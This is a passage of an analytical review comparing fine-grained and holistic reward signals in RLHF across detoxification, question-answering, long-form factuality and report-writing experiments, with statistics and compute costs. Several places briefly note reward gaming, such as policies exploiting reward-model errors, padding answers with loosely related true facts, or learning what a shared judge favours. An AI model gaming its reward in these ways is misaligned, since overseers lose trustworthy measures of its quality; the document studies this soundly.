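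A continuation of 48 tokens holds perhaps two or three sentences. Suppose there are three, and their effects on toxicity are independent and have equal variance. The score of the whole continuation then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with the effect of any one sentence, because the other two add noise. A policy that gets a separate score for each sentence doesn't have to average out this noise over many samples. This advantage should grow with the number of sentences, so such short outputs are a fairly demanding test.

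The lighter KL penalty may also have sped up learning, since it restrains the policy less from the first step onward. The learning curves are therefore weaker evidence for sentence rewards than the final scores, where a lighter penalty would have shown up as worse fluency.

Dense rewards may help partly by making training more stable, whether or not they locate errors. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which introduced the ABC method, trained policies to write positive text within set length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Training with a single final reward became less stable as the text got longer. Training stayed stable when the same score was spread evenly over all the tokens, even though an even spread doesn't show which part of the text earned the score. Sentence rewards might therefore have helped GPT-2 somewhat even if they had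 fallen on the wrong sentences.

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used the same prompts and scorer but obtained the dense signal from a language model. This critic identified the parts of each continuation responsible for its toxicity score, and the tokens in those parts received an extra reward. The policy still received the score for the whole continuation at the last token. The researchers tried GPT-3.5 as a critic for GPT-2 large, and Llama 2 7B as a critic of its own text. In both cases, the policy needed fewer training samples than one that received only the final score.

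Training on the critic's rewards alone also worked better than training on the final score alone, even though success was measured by the final score. This extends the finding about learning speed to a policy roughly nine times the size of GPT-2 large. It tests the effect of reward density less cleanly than the original experiment, because the critic's rewards also reflect what the critic has learned about offensive language, whereas the sentence rewards of Wu and colleagues only divide Perspective's score among the sentences.

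### Question answering: automatic scores

The second experiment compared four versions of T5-large on the 948 test questions of QA-Feedback. The first was the starting policy, trained on 1,000 human-written answers. Two more continued from it with PPO, one using the holistic reward and the other using the three aspect rewards. The fourth learned from human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions, without reinforcement learning. Each answer took about 15 minutes to write, compared with about 6 minutes for either kind of feedback.

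| Version of T5-large | Sub-sentences free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| All human-written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Holistic reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Three aspect rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The holistic reward achieved almost half of the aspect rewards' improvement in factuality and four-fifths of their improvement in completeness. The clearest difference is in relevance, which fell by 3.1 points under the holistic reward and did not change under the aspect rewards. The aspect rewards therefore made answers more factual and complete without making them less relevant.

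In one example from Wu and colleagues, the starting policy was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 and wrongly gave Arthur Meighen's term as 1920 to 1926. Both policies trained with PPO corrected the dates, but the holistic policy then added an unrequested sentence about the years Meighen led the Conservative Party.

The first three columns of scores come from the reward models that trained the fine-grained policy, so its scores would also have risen if it had learned to exploit their mistakes. The holistic policy never trained on those reward models, so it could not have learned to exploit them. Wu and colleagues also chose the weights of the three rewards partly so that all three scores would rise during training, and the holistic reward had no comparable weights to adjust.

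The two policies have nearly the same ROUGE score, at 49.93 and 49.84. ROUGE is the only score in the table that did not come from a training reward, but it measures only word overlap, so it isn't very sensitive to errors. ChatGPT, given one example of the format, scored only 40.92. Wu and colleagues found its answers mostly factual and concise but short on background information.

Whether readers want that background depends on the question. One question was when the Rams, an American football team, went to St. Louis. ChatGPT replied in one sentence that they moved in 1995. The fine-grained policy first explained what the Rams are, when the team was founded and when it moved to Los Angeles, and only mentioned the move to St. Louis in its fourth sentence. The annotators judged relevance by ASQA's reference answers, which contain a good deal of background, so the policy learned ASQA's standard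 for a good answer.

### Question answering: human judgements

The crowdworkers who had annotated the training data also assessed answers to 200 test questions, as a check that does not depend on the reward models. They marked relevance and factual errors as they had in the training data. Both kinds of reinforcement learning greatly reduced factual errors, and the fine-grained policy made the fewest. The holistic policy produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting policy, while the fine-grained policy produced slightly less. These results agree with the automatic scores and suggest that the gain in factuality was real.

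The workers also compared answers in pairs, once for completeness and once for overall quality. Most comparisons of completeness ended in a tie, so the number of decisive verdicts is much smaller than 200. A sign test shows how easily chance could produce a split between wins and losses. It ignores the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give a result at least as uneven. For 39 wins and 19 losses, the probability is

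$$p = 2 \sum_{i=39}^{58} \binom{58}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{58} \approx 0.012$$

where the factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven result in the other direction. The table converts the published percentages to counts and applies the same test to each comparison.

| Fine-grained policy compared with | Judged on | Wins | Ties | Losses | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Completeness | 46 | 131 | 23 | 0.008 |
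| T5-large trained on all human-written answers | Completeness | 44 | 122 | 34 | 0.31 |
| Holistic policy | Completeness | 39 | 142 | 19 | 0.012 |
| Holistic policy | Overall quality | 61 | 90 | 49 | 0.29 |

The gain in completeness over the holistic policy is unlikely to be luck, although the two policies tied on 71% of questions. The gain in overall quality could easily be luck, because two equally good policies would produce a split at least as uneven as 61 to 49 about 29% of the time. If the true split were 61 to 49, a study would need about 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than the test set contains. The paper claims that the fine-grained policy was also more complete than the version trained on all the human-written answers, but this rests on an equally uncertain lead of 44 to 34.

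The comparison of overall quality matters most for deciding between the two methods, because it is the only one that does not define quality in terms of the three aspects. It also favours the holistic policy, which was trained on this kind of judgement. Even so, the fine-grained policy did at least about as well, which is a respectable result. It won 55% of the comparisons that were not ties, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 46% to 65%, so it may have been slightly worse or a good deal better.

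The test assumes the 200 verdicts are independent, but they may not be. There were only 15 workers, so one with a strong preference for detail could have influenced many of the verdicts.

### What each experiment isolates

The detoxification experiment varies only the density of the reward. Apart from any effect of the tuned settings, the better result with sentence rewards must come from where the rewards were placed.

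In the question-answering experiment, the fine-grained policy differed from the holistic one in several respects at the same time:

- It received rewards after sub-sentences and sentences as well as at the end of the answer.
- It received separate scores for relevance, factuality and completeness.
- Its relevance and factuality models learned from marked errors, and the holistic model learned from comparisons of whole answers.
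- It had three reward models instead of one.
- It trained with a KL weight of 0.3 and a $\lambda$ of 0.95, against 0.2 and 0.99.

Any of these could have produced the improvement. Training two more policies would have helped to separate the first two. One would receive all three aspect scores at the end of the answer, which would show whether separate aspects help without dense rewards. The other would receive a single overall score for each sentence. Wu and colleagues did remove one reward at a time, but those experiments don't separate the two explanations, because each remaining reward kept its usual density. They show that the policy responded to each reward, which would also be true if all the rewards had arrived at the end.

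The type of label may have mattered a great deal. The holistic reward model was only 57.2% accurate, so it gave the baseline a very noisy signal. Both kinds of feedback took the same time to collect, which makes the comparison a fair test of what a developer should ask 15 annotators to do with six minutes per question. It is weaker evidence on whether several rewards would beat one good holistic reward. When Lai and colleagues used a much larger holistic reward model on the same data, the policy trained on factuality alone still won more often. This is some evidence that the weak baseline doesn't explain the whole result, though GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge.

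### Later studies on the same data

Researchers kept using QA-Feedback after 2023, often for other purposes. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) and *Merge and Guide* (2025) reused its released reward models to study trade-offs between objectives. Two other papers are more directly relevant to the original result.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, tested whether more accurate aspect reward models produce better policies. They saved many checkpoints of each reward model during its training. The relevance model's checkpoints, for instance, ranged in accuracy from 49% to 69%. They then used these checkpoints as rewards to train T5-small, T5-base and T5-large with PPO. For relevance, factuality and completeness, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. If this is right, the holistic reward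 model's low accuracy does not by itself explain why its policy did worse.

The finding has two weaknesses. First, each reward model had many moderately accurate versions but only one most accurate version, so a moderately accurate one would often perform best by chance even if accuracy made no difference. Second, the paper evaluated the policies with reward models it calls independent, but their accuracies exactly match those Wu and colleagues reported, so they are probably the original reward models, which share their training data and architecture with the ones being tested.

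*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used much larger models, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and reward models that started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The reward models all learned from the overall preferences in QA-Feedback rather than its marked errors. One gave each response a single score, and five, including the paper's own method, Q-RM, scored every token. This tests the effect of denser rewards without separate rewards for each aspect. The table shows the average of the relevance, factuality and completeness scores for PPO and for REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that needs no value model. Before reinforcement learning, the average was 0.547.

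| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 0.561 | 0.581 |
| Four earlier token-level methods | 0.551 to 0.563 | 0.554 to 0.558 |
| Q-RM | 0.596 | 0.592 |

Token-level rewards did worse than the single score in seven of the ten comparisons. Only Q-RM did better under both PPO and REINFORCE, and its lead under PPO came mostly from relevance, with almost no difference in factuality. Q-RM also changes how PPO computes the advantage, so the denser reward may not explain all of that lead. The paper gives standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07 for these averages. Q-RM's lead over the single score is 0.035 under PPO and 0.010 under REINFORCE, so either could be noise.

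The scores are also doubtful. They come from the original aspect reward models, which learned only from T5-large's mistakes. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama policy scored 0.44 on relevance and 0.67 on factuality. If those figures are on the same scale as the earlier ones, a newer and larger model did worse than T5-large, which had scored 0.51 and 0.75. The factuality model's weakness on rephrased text may partly explain this, since a Llama model may well rephrase more than T5 did.

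Neither paper compared a larger policy trained on all three aspect rewards together with one trained on a holistic reward. The evidence comparing the two approaches on this dataset still comes from T5-large and 200 test questions.

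## Which other long-form tasks improve?

In the QA-Feedback experiments, a small model wrote answers of about 100 tokens and could copy from the passages in its prompt. Since 2025, researchers have tried combined rewards on two harder tasks, using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: answering factual questions from memory, in responses that contain dozens of claims, and writing reports of several sections. Many of the published gains compare the trained model with the same model before training, which shows that reinforcement learning helped but not that several rewards did better than one. The more useful comparisons are often in the ablations.

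### Three rewards for long factual answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before it answers and to make fewer false claims. Their reward relies on VeriScore, a checking method in which language models extract the verifiable claims from an answer and compare each one with web search results. If an answer $y$ contains $T$ claims and the search results support $F$ of them, the reward is

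$$R(x,y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term equals $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one that the starting model wrote, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. Each term discourages a different kind of bad answer:

- The first term is the share of claims that are supported, or factual precision. It discourages false claims, but a policy could raise it by claiming very little, since one safe fact is much easier to get right than fifty.
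- The second term rewards detail. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before.
- The third term rewards relevance. Without it, a policy could recite the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question. Something like this happened in an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

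The weights determine how much of one quality the policy should give up for another. With $\mu = 0.1$, winning the judge's comparison is worth about ten percentage points of precision. Doubling the number of supported claims is worth about 0.7 points with $\lambda = 0.01$ (since $0.01 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.007$) and about seven points with $\lambda = 0.1$.

Chen and colleagues trained a policy on each of several combinations. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is measured against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

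| Rewards used in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
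| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model was trained on precision and relevance, with the detail weight set to zero. Compared with the policy trained on precision alone, it was slightly less precise and gave slightly fewer supported facts, but its win rate was 10.9 points higher. Adding the relevance reward therefore made the answers more useful, but all of the improvement in factuality came from the precision reward.

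Training on the precision reward alone also didn't make the answers less detailed. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, because it gives answers with more claims a higher score at the same precision. One true claim scores 1/2, while fifty score 50/51. But the win rate fell as the policy filled its answers with true statements barely related to the question. Adding the detail reward made this worse. Its effect looks too large for a reward equivalent to less than a point of precision, so some of the difference between those two rows may be due to chance variation between training runs.

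Some of the improvement over the starting model came from supervised training before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts, then trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each. This raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised precision by another 12 points and brought the number of supported claims above its starting level.

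VeriScore, an automatic scorer, supplied both the training reward and the test scores for these results, although with different underlying models, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

### An attempt to reproduce the result

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including this one. They used the released supervised data, but ran reinforcement learning for only 400 steps, 11% of the published training. They also trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the network. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5 points. The number of supported claims fell on both, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported increases.

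That run left out the relevance reward, but Amatya and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated it with the full reward. The table compares the repeated run with the published one at each stage. Each cell gives precision and the number of supported claims per answer.

| Stage | Biographies, published | Biographies, reproduced | Alpaca-Fact, published | Alpaca-Fact, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
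| Before training | 25.9%, 10.3 | 35.1%, 12.0 | 60.2%, 30.7 | 61.8%, 19.9 |
| After the supervised stage | 36.5%, 8.9 | 35.3%, 10.3 | 70.1%, 22.9 | 61.6%, 17.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.1%, 14.8 | 34.2%, 10.1 | 79.7%, 36.9 | 62.4%, 17.6 |

The smaller budget can explain the loss of detail. In both studies, the supervised stage reduced the number of supported claims. Reinforcement learning then raised that number well above the starting level in the published run, but changed almost nothing in the reproduction, where the average reward rose by only 0.014 in the first run. The resulting policy looks like the supervised model, as it should when reinforcement learning has barely begun. Adapters also generally need a higher learning rate than full training, but Amatya and colleagues kept the original rate. They write that the run "bounds a tenth of the budget rather than the method".

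The budget for reinforcement learning cannot explain the middle row, though. The published supervised stage raised precision by about ten points on each benchmark before reinforcement learning began, but Amatya and colleagues saw no gain from supervised training on the same 3,000 examples. Differences in testing may be part of the reason. They gave the model only the question and limited its output to 1,024 tokens, presumably including its reasoning. The model used the expected reasoning format in only 83% of biographies and 60% of Alpaca-Fact answers. The untrained model's precision on biographies also differs by nine points between the two studies, which used different numbers of biography prompts. The reproduction is therefore weak evidence against the reward, but it suggests that the published gain depends on details of the setup.

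A second group, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), had more success with the same reward, which they used as a baseline for their own method in *Only Say What You Know*. Training Llama-3.1-8B with the reward raised its average F1 score over five benchmarks from 61.5 to 68.0. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and a recall score, which counts supported claims up to a target number. The gain suggests the reward can work outside the group that designed it, at least on the same family of models.

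VeriScore's mistakes are mostly rejections of true claims. Two of the researchers on the reproduction labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on this reward will therefore lose credit for some true claims because the search found no support for them, and it may learn to favour facts that are easy to find online.

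Amatya and colleagues also tested FactAlign, a 2024 method that labels each sentence, as well as the whole response, as desirable or undesirable according to whether its facts check out, and trains the policy on those labels. The released model, which was trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made slightly more supported claims per answer than the original and fewer unsupported ones (12.0, compared with 14.7). F1 rose by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2). But when they used the method to train a smaller model, without the general preference data in the original recipe, F1 fell by 2.6 points. Both comparisons are with a model that had no factuality training, so neither shows whether labelling sentences works better than labelling whole responses.

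### A checklist of facts the model already knows

Counting supported claims rewards a policy for any true statement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward it for stating particular facts. Their method, KLCF, prepares a checklist for each training question:

1. The starting model answers the question eight times.
2. A language model splits the answers into separate claims, and another checks each claim against Wikipedia.
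3. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant details, become the checklist.

The supported and refuted claims from all the questions also serve as training data for a reward model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking it up. The policy can then be trained without web searches.

During training, a model marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. These counts give two rewards:

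$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}} + N_{\text{missing}}} \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}}}$$

Suppose the checklist for the question about autumn leaves has three items: trees stop replacing chlorophyll, the yellow pigments were there all summer, and some trees make a red pigment in autumn. The answer states the first, contradicts the second and omits the third. Its recall is 1/3 and its precision is 1/2. A third reward, truthfulness, averages the reward model's estimates over every claim in the answer, including those not on the checklist. The total reward is a weighted sum of these three, plus smaller terms for format, length and general quality.

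Every item on the checklist has already appeared in the starting model's output. The policy can therefore raise its recall without guessing, but it won't learn facts that the starting model lacked.

Li and colleagues compared KLCF with simpler rewards on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Two of the baselines used FActScore, an earlier method that checks claims one by one. The table shows results on LongFact, a set of questions that require answers several paragraphs long. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 64.

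| Rewards used in training | Recall | Precision | F1 | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.403 | 0.760 | 0.507 | |
| FActScore | 0.406 | 0.780 | 0.504 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.652 | 0.757 | 0.685 | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 0.668 | 0.783 | 0.692 | 79.3% |

The single reward improved precision a little and made the answers much less appealing to the judge. Adding a reward for the number of claims produced almost all of KLCF's improvement in F1. On Factory, a benchmark of harder questions, this simpler pair of rewards scored slightly higher than KLCF, at 0.247 against 0.242. The main benefit seems to come from rewarding quantity as well as accuracy, and the checklist adds little to F1. KLCF's higher win rate may reflect better-chosen facts, but its reward also includes a preference model's score, which could have raised the win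 rate.

An ablation by Li and colleagues on the base version of Qwen2.5-14B shows what each of the three rewards does by varying only their weights. LongWiki's questions are based on Wikipedia topics. The win rate is for LongFact.

| Weights: recall, precision, truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
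| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Li and colleagues describe a steady trade-off in which more weight on truthfulness raises precision and lowers recall. Precision did rise steadily. But recall hardly changed as the truthfulness weight went from 0 to 1/2, and it collapsed only when the recall reward disappeared. A developer may thus have a good deal of freedom in choosing the weights, as long as no important aspect has a weight of zero. (Recall and precision are safer guides than the published F1 scores for LongWiki. Several of those exceed the average of the two, which is impossible if all three cover the same answers.)

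The policy trained on truthfulness alone had the highest FActScore, 69.6%, compared with 61.2% for the balanced weights that the researchers preferred. It also left out the most information, so FActScore alone is a poor basis for choosing between the policies.

### A single pass-or-fail score

The binary retrieval-augmented reward, a method from 2025, scores the whole answer at once, without decomposition. A verifier compares the answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The answer about autumn leaves would get 0 because of its claim about yellow pigments, the same reward as an answer with ten false claims.

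A pass-or-fail score has some advantages over precision. If one of ten claims is false, precision is 0.90, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises it to 0.95. The pass-or-fail score stays at 0 until the false claim is removed. It also penalises only claims that the evidence contradicts, so a true claim that the search fails to confirm does not lower the score.

The disadvantage is that long answers rarely pass. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence. An answer with 10 claims then passes 60% of the time, and one with 40 claims passes only 13% of the time. If the policy writes eight 40-claim answers to a question, there is a 33% chance that all of them fail, and under GRPO the policy then learns nothing from the group. An answer with no claims always passes, so the KL penalty, rather than the reward, has to keep the policy from drifting towards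 such answers.

Luo and colleagues trained four models with this reward and with the three-part reward of Chen and colleagues. The table gives the average F1 score over five benchmarks.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Three-part reward | Pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
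| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards' results always differed by less than 0.7 points, and each reward did better on two models. The choice of model mattered far more, since both rewards improved Llama by more than six points but did little for the two smaller Qwen models.

Splitting the reward into three parts did not improve F1. But F1 combines precision with the number of supported claims and doesn't measure whether those claims answer the question. In Chen and colleagues' own ablation, the second reward helped with relevance, so this comparison could easily have missed the benefit. The comparison does show that a factuality reward can be effective without partial credit.

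Luo and colleagues got better results by using detailed feedback without reinforcement learning. They labelled each step of a model's reasoning reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to keep only what the reliable steps supported. The policy then learned to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. On every model, this scored 3.3 to 3.9 points higher than training with the better of the two rewards. GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and ran the scoring, which may have favoured this method. The researchers also had more reason to tune their own method than the baselines. Still, the result suggests that fine-grained judgements can be useful without being turned into rewards.

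### Reports scored section by section

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, applied both kinds of finer reward to long reports. The policy receives a question and an outline and writes one section at a time. For each section it writes eight candidates, all of which continue the same earlier text. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each candidate three scores from 0 to 5:

- Adherence measures how well the section fits its title and the outline.
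- Coherence measures whether it follows logically from the earlier sections and agrees with them.
- Relevance measures whether it addresses the question.

Each candidate's reward is the average of its three scores, and GRPO computes the candidate's advantage relative to the eight candidates for that section. The candidates share the same earlier text, so a bad section elsewhere in the report no longer reduces the credit a good section gets.

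Xu and colleagues compared this with a single score for the whole document and with a single overall score for each section. The table shows results on DeepResearch Bench, which uses a scale of 0 to 100 to score reports that combine information from many sources. All systems received the same reference documents.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
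| One score per document | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| One score per section | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| Three scores per section, averaged | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

This separates the effect of denser rewards from the effect of scoring separate aspects, which Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment could not do. Moving from one score per document to one per section added 0.5 to 2.0 points, and splitting each section's score into three aspects added another 1.1 to 2.4. On Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues also tried scoring the three aspects in each section but rewarding every section with the total for the whole document. This version reached 34.16, so separate aspects helped a little even without denser rewards, though less than the two changes combined.

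For the smallest Qwen model, however, training with a document-level score was less effective than generating eight reports and keeping the one the judge scored highest. That method scored 34.80 without any training, but it did little to improve the other two models' results.

All three aspects were necessary. When Xu and colleagues removed one at a time on Qwen3-32B, the score fell to 36.36 without adherence, 36.04 without coherence and 35.03 without relevance. All three results are below the 36.48 reached by training with one overall score per section, and the last is also below the model's score before training. An overall score can at least partly reflect a quality that no separate aspect covers. The results fit Collins and colleagues' finding that fine-grained reward models fail when they leave out what matters.

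Shorter segments improved scores only up to a point. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, reports scored 34.26 with two segments, 36.95 with six, 33.20 with eight, and 33.58 with ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that dividing a document very finely makes it less coherent.

The way the method assigns credit may contribute to that harm. Xu and colleagues describe the rewards of all other sections as interference when the policy learns from a given section. This is right for earlier sections, which the current one can't affect. But a section can make later ones better or worse, for example by using up material they need or by introducing a term without defining it. A section's coherence score depends only on that section and the ones before it, so any penalty falls on the later section rather than the one that caused the problem.

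The same judge supplied the training rewards and evaluated the finished reports, which gives an advantage to any policy that has learned what that judge scores highly. The policy trained on a single document score had the same chance to learn this, and a second judge from the Qwen family ranked the systems in the same order. Human annotators also preferred the reports from section-level training, with an average rank of 1.84, against 2.41 for the single score and 2.72 for the untrained model. These averages should add up to 6 if each annotator ranked three reports first, second and third, but they add up to 6.97. Unless there were many ties, something is wrong with the figures, so they only weakly support the automatic results.

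None of the three aspects measures whether the report is true. A section could follow the outline, continue smoothly from the previous section and address the question, but still misstate its sources. A developer who wanted accurate reports would need to add a factuality reward, and the experiments on reports don't show how it would interact with the other three.

### How the results compare

| Task and policy | Aspects rewarded | Compared with | Result |
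|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers, Llama-3.1-8B (Chen and colleagues) | Precision and relevance | Precision alone | Win rate 54.4% against 43.5%, with precision 1.6 points lower |
| Factual answers, Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the training (Amatya and colleagues) | Precision and relevance | No training | No significant change in precision |
| Factual answers, FactAlign's released model (Amatya and colleagues) | Factuality, for each sentence and the whole response | No factuality training | F1 higher by 2.7 points |
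| Factual answers, 14-billion-parameter Qwen (Li and colleagues) | Recall, precision and truthfulness | FActScore alone | F1 of 0.692 against 0.504 |
| Factual answers, same Qwen model (Li and colleagues) | Recall, precision and truthfulness | FActScore and number of claims | F1 of 0.692 against 0.685 |
| Factual answers, four models (Luo and colleagues) | Precision, detail and relevance | One pass-or-fail score | Less than 0.7 points apart |
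| Reports, three models (Xu and colleagues) | Adherence, coherence and relevance in each section | One score per document | Higher by 2.2 to 3.6 points |
| Reports, same three models (Xu and colleagues) | Adherence, coherence and relevance in each section | One overall score per section | Higher by 1.1 to 2.4 points |

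## What does it cost compared with a single reward?

Wu and colleagues report that training with three reward models took roughly 1% longer than training with one. They list the extra computing time and GPU memory as a limitation, but the added time was small because scoring took up so little of the run. In their experiment, the search for reward weights added more computation than the extra scoring did. Scoring does take substantial computation, however, when a language model acts as the judge.

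### Why three reward models added only 1%

For $N$ answers and $K$ aspects, a training step takes roughly

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{update}} + N \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\, c_k$$

where $T_{\text{gen}}$ and $T_{\text{update}}$ are the times needed to generate the answers and to update the policy, $n_k$ is the number of passes through reward model $k$ for each answer, and $c_k$ is the time per pass. With a holistic reward, the sum has a single term.

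The question-answering run took about 15 hours on two A100 GPUs and covered 80,000 sampled answers, or about 0.68 seconds per answer. The fine-grained policy needed two more scoring passes per answer than the holistic one, which added about 1%, or 7 milliseconds, so each pass took 3 or 4 milliseconds. At that rate, training with ten aspect reward models would take less than 5% longer than training with one.

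The reward model passes took little compute, partly because the models were small. Longformer-base has about 150 million parameters, against roughly 770 million for the T5-large policy. Each reward model also needed just one pass per answer, because it processes the whole text at once and scores every segment at the separators. Generating a 100-token answer takes 100 passes through the policy, one for each token in sequence. The update then takes forward and backward passes through both the policy and the value model.

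The three encoders also need little memory, less than 1 GB of an 80 GB GPU at two bytes per parameter. Three reward models of 8 billion parameters each, a common size today, would need 48 GB, compared with 16 GB for one. A single network that outputs several scores would avoid this increase. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes reward models trained this way on ratings of several attributes. The three models of Wu and colleagues could not share a forward pass so easily, since the relevance model, unlike the other two, doesn't take the passages as input.

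### When each segment needs its own pass

In the detoxification experiment, Perspective gave one score per request, so the holistic reward needed one request per continuation, while the sentence-level reward needed one after every sentence. Each sentence-level request also included all the earlier sentences in the continuation. A continuation of three 16-token sentences therefore required three requests totaling 96 tokens, instead of one request of 48 tokens.

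At three requests per continuation instead of one, a training run with 200,000 continuations would need 600,000 requests. Perspective runs on its provider's servers, so the extra requests use none of the developer's GPU time, but they take time to return. If each took a tenth of a second and the program sent them one by one, the extra 400,000 would add about 11 hours. Wu and colleagues give a single figure of about 22 hours on two GPUs for this experiment, so it's unclear how much of this delay they avoided by sending requests in parallel.

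Liu and colleagues write the general difference as two formulas. Let $C(L)$ be the cost of one pass over $L$ tokens, $L_x$ the length of the prompt, $L_y$ the length of the response, and $L_{1:s}$ the length of its first $s$ segments:

$$C_{\text{one pass}} = C(L_x + L_y) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{repeated}} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} C(L_x + L_{1:s})$$

If a scorer starts again after every segment, the number of tokens it processes grows roughly with the square of the response's length when the segments have similar lengths. For a prompt of 200 tokens and a response of 100 sentences with 30 tokens each, one pass processes 3,200 tokens, while starting again after every sentence processes 171,500, about 54 times as many. This hardly matters for short answers, but for long reports a developer needs a reward model that scores all the segments together. *S2T-RLHF* requires a similar amount of computation because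 it scores the whole response again for each deleted word.

### Reward models and the search for weights

Training the three fine-grained reward models before reinforcement learning took 7 GPU-hours, compared with 4 for the single holistic model. The relevance model took one hour on one GPU, the factuality model two hours on one GPU, and the completeness model two hours on two GPUs. Wu and colleagues also tried different learning rates and other settings for each reward model. If they tested all 12 combinations they list, the totals rise to 84 GPU-hours for the fine-grained models and 48 for the holistic one.

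Choosing the weights takes more compute, because the only way to see how a weight affects the policy is to train the policy with it. Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5 and searched a grid of relevance and completeness weights from 0 to 0.5. They do not state the spacing, but steps of 0.1 would give 36 points, and a full run at every point would take about 1,080 GPU-hours in total.

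| Question-answering experiment | Three aspect rewards | One holistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on 2,853 training questions | 285 hours of work, about $4,700 | 285 hours of work, about $4,700 |
| Training the reward models once | 7 GPU-hours | 4 GPU-hours |
| One reinforcement learning run | about 30 GPU-hours | about 30 GPU-hours |
| One run for each of 36 weight settings | about 1,080 GPU-hours | not needed |

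The last row is an upper estimate, since the researchers may have used a coarser grid or stopped unpromising runs early. They had to tune the learning rate, the KL weight and two other settings for both kinds of reward, so the holistic policy also needed more than one run. Fine-grained rewards add the search over weights to this tuning. With the same spacing, a fourth aspect would multiply the number of weight combinations by six.

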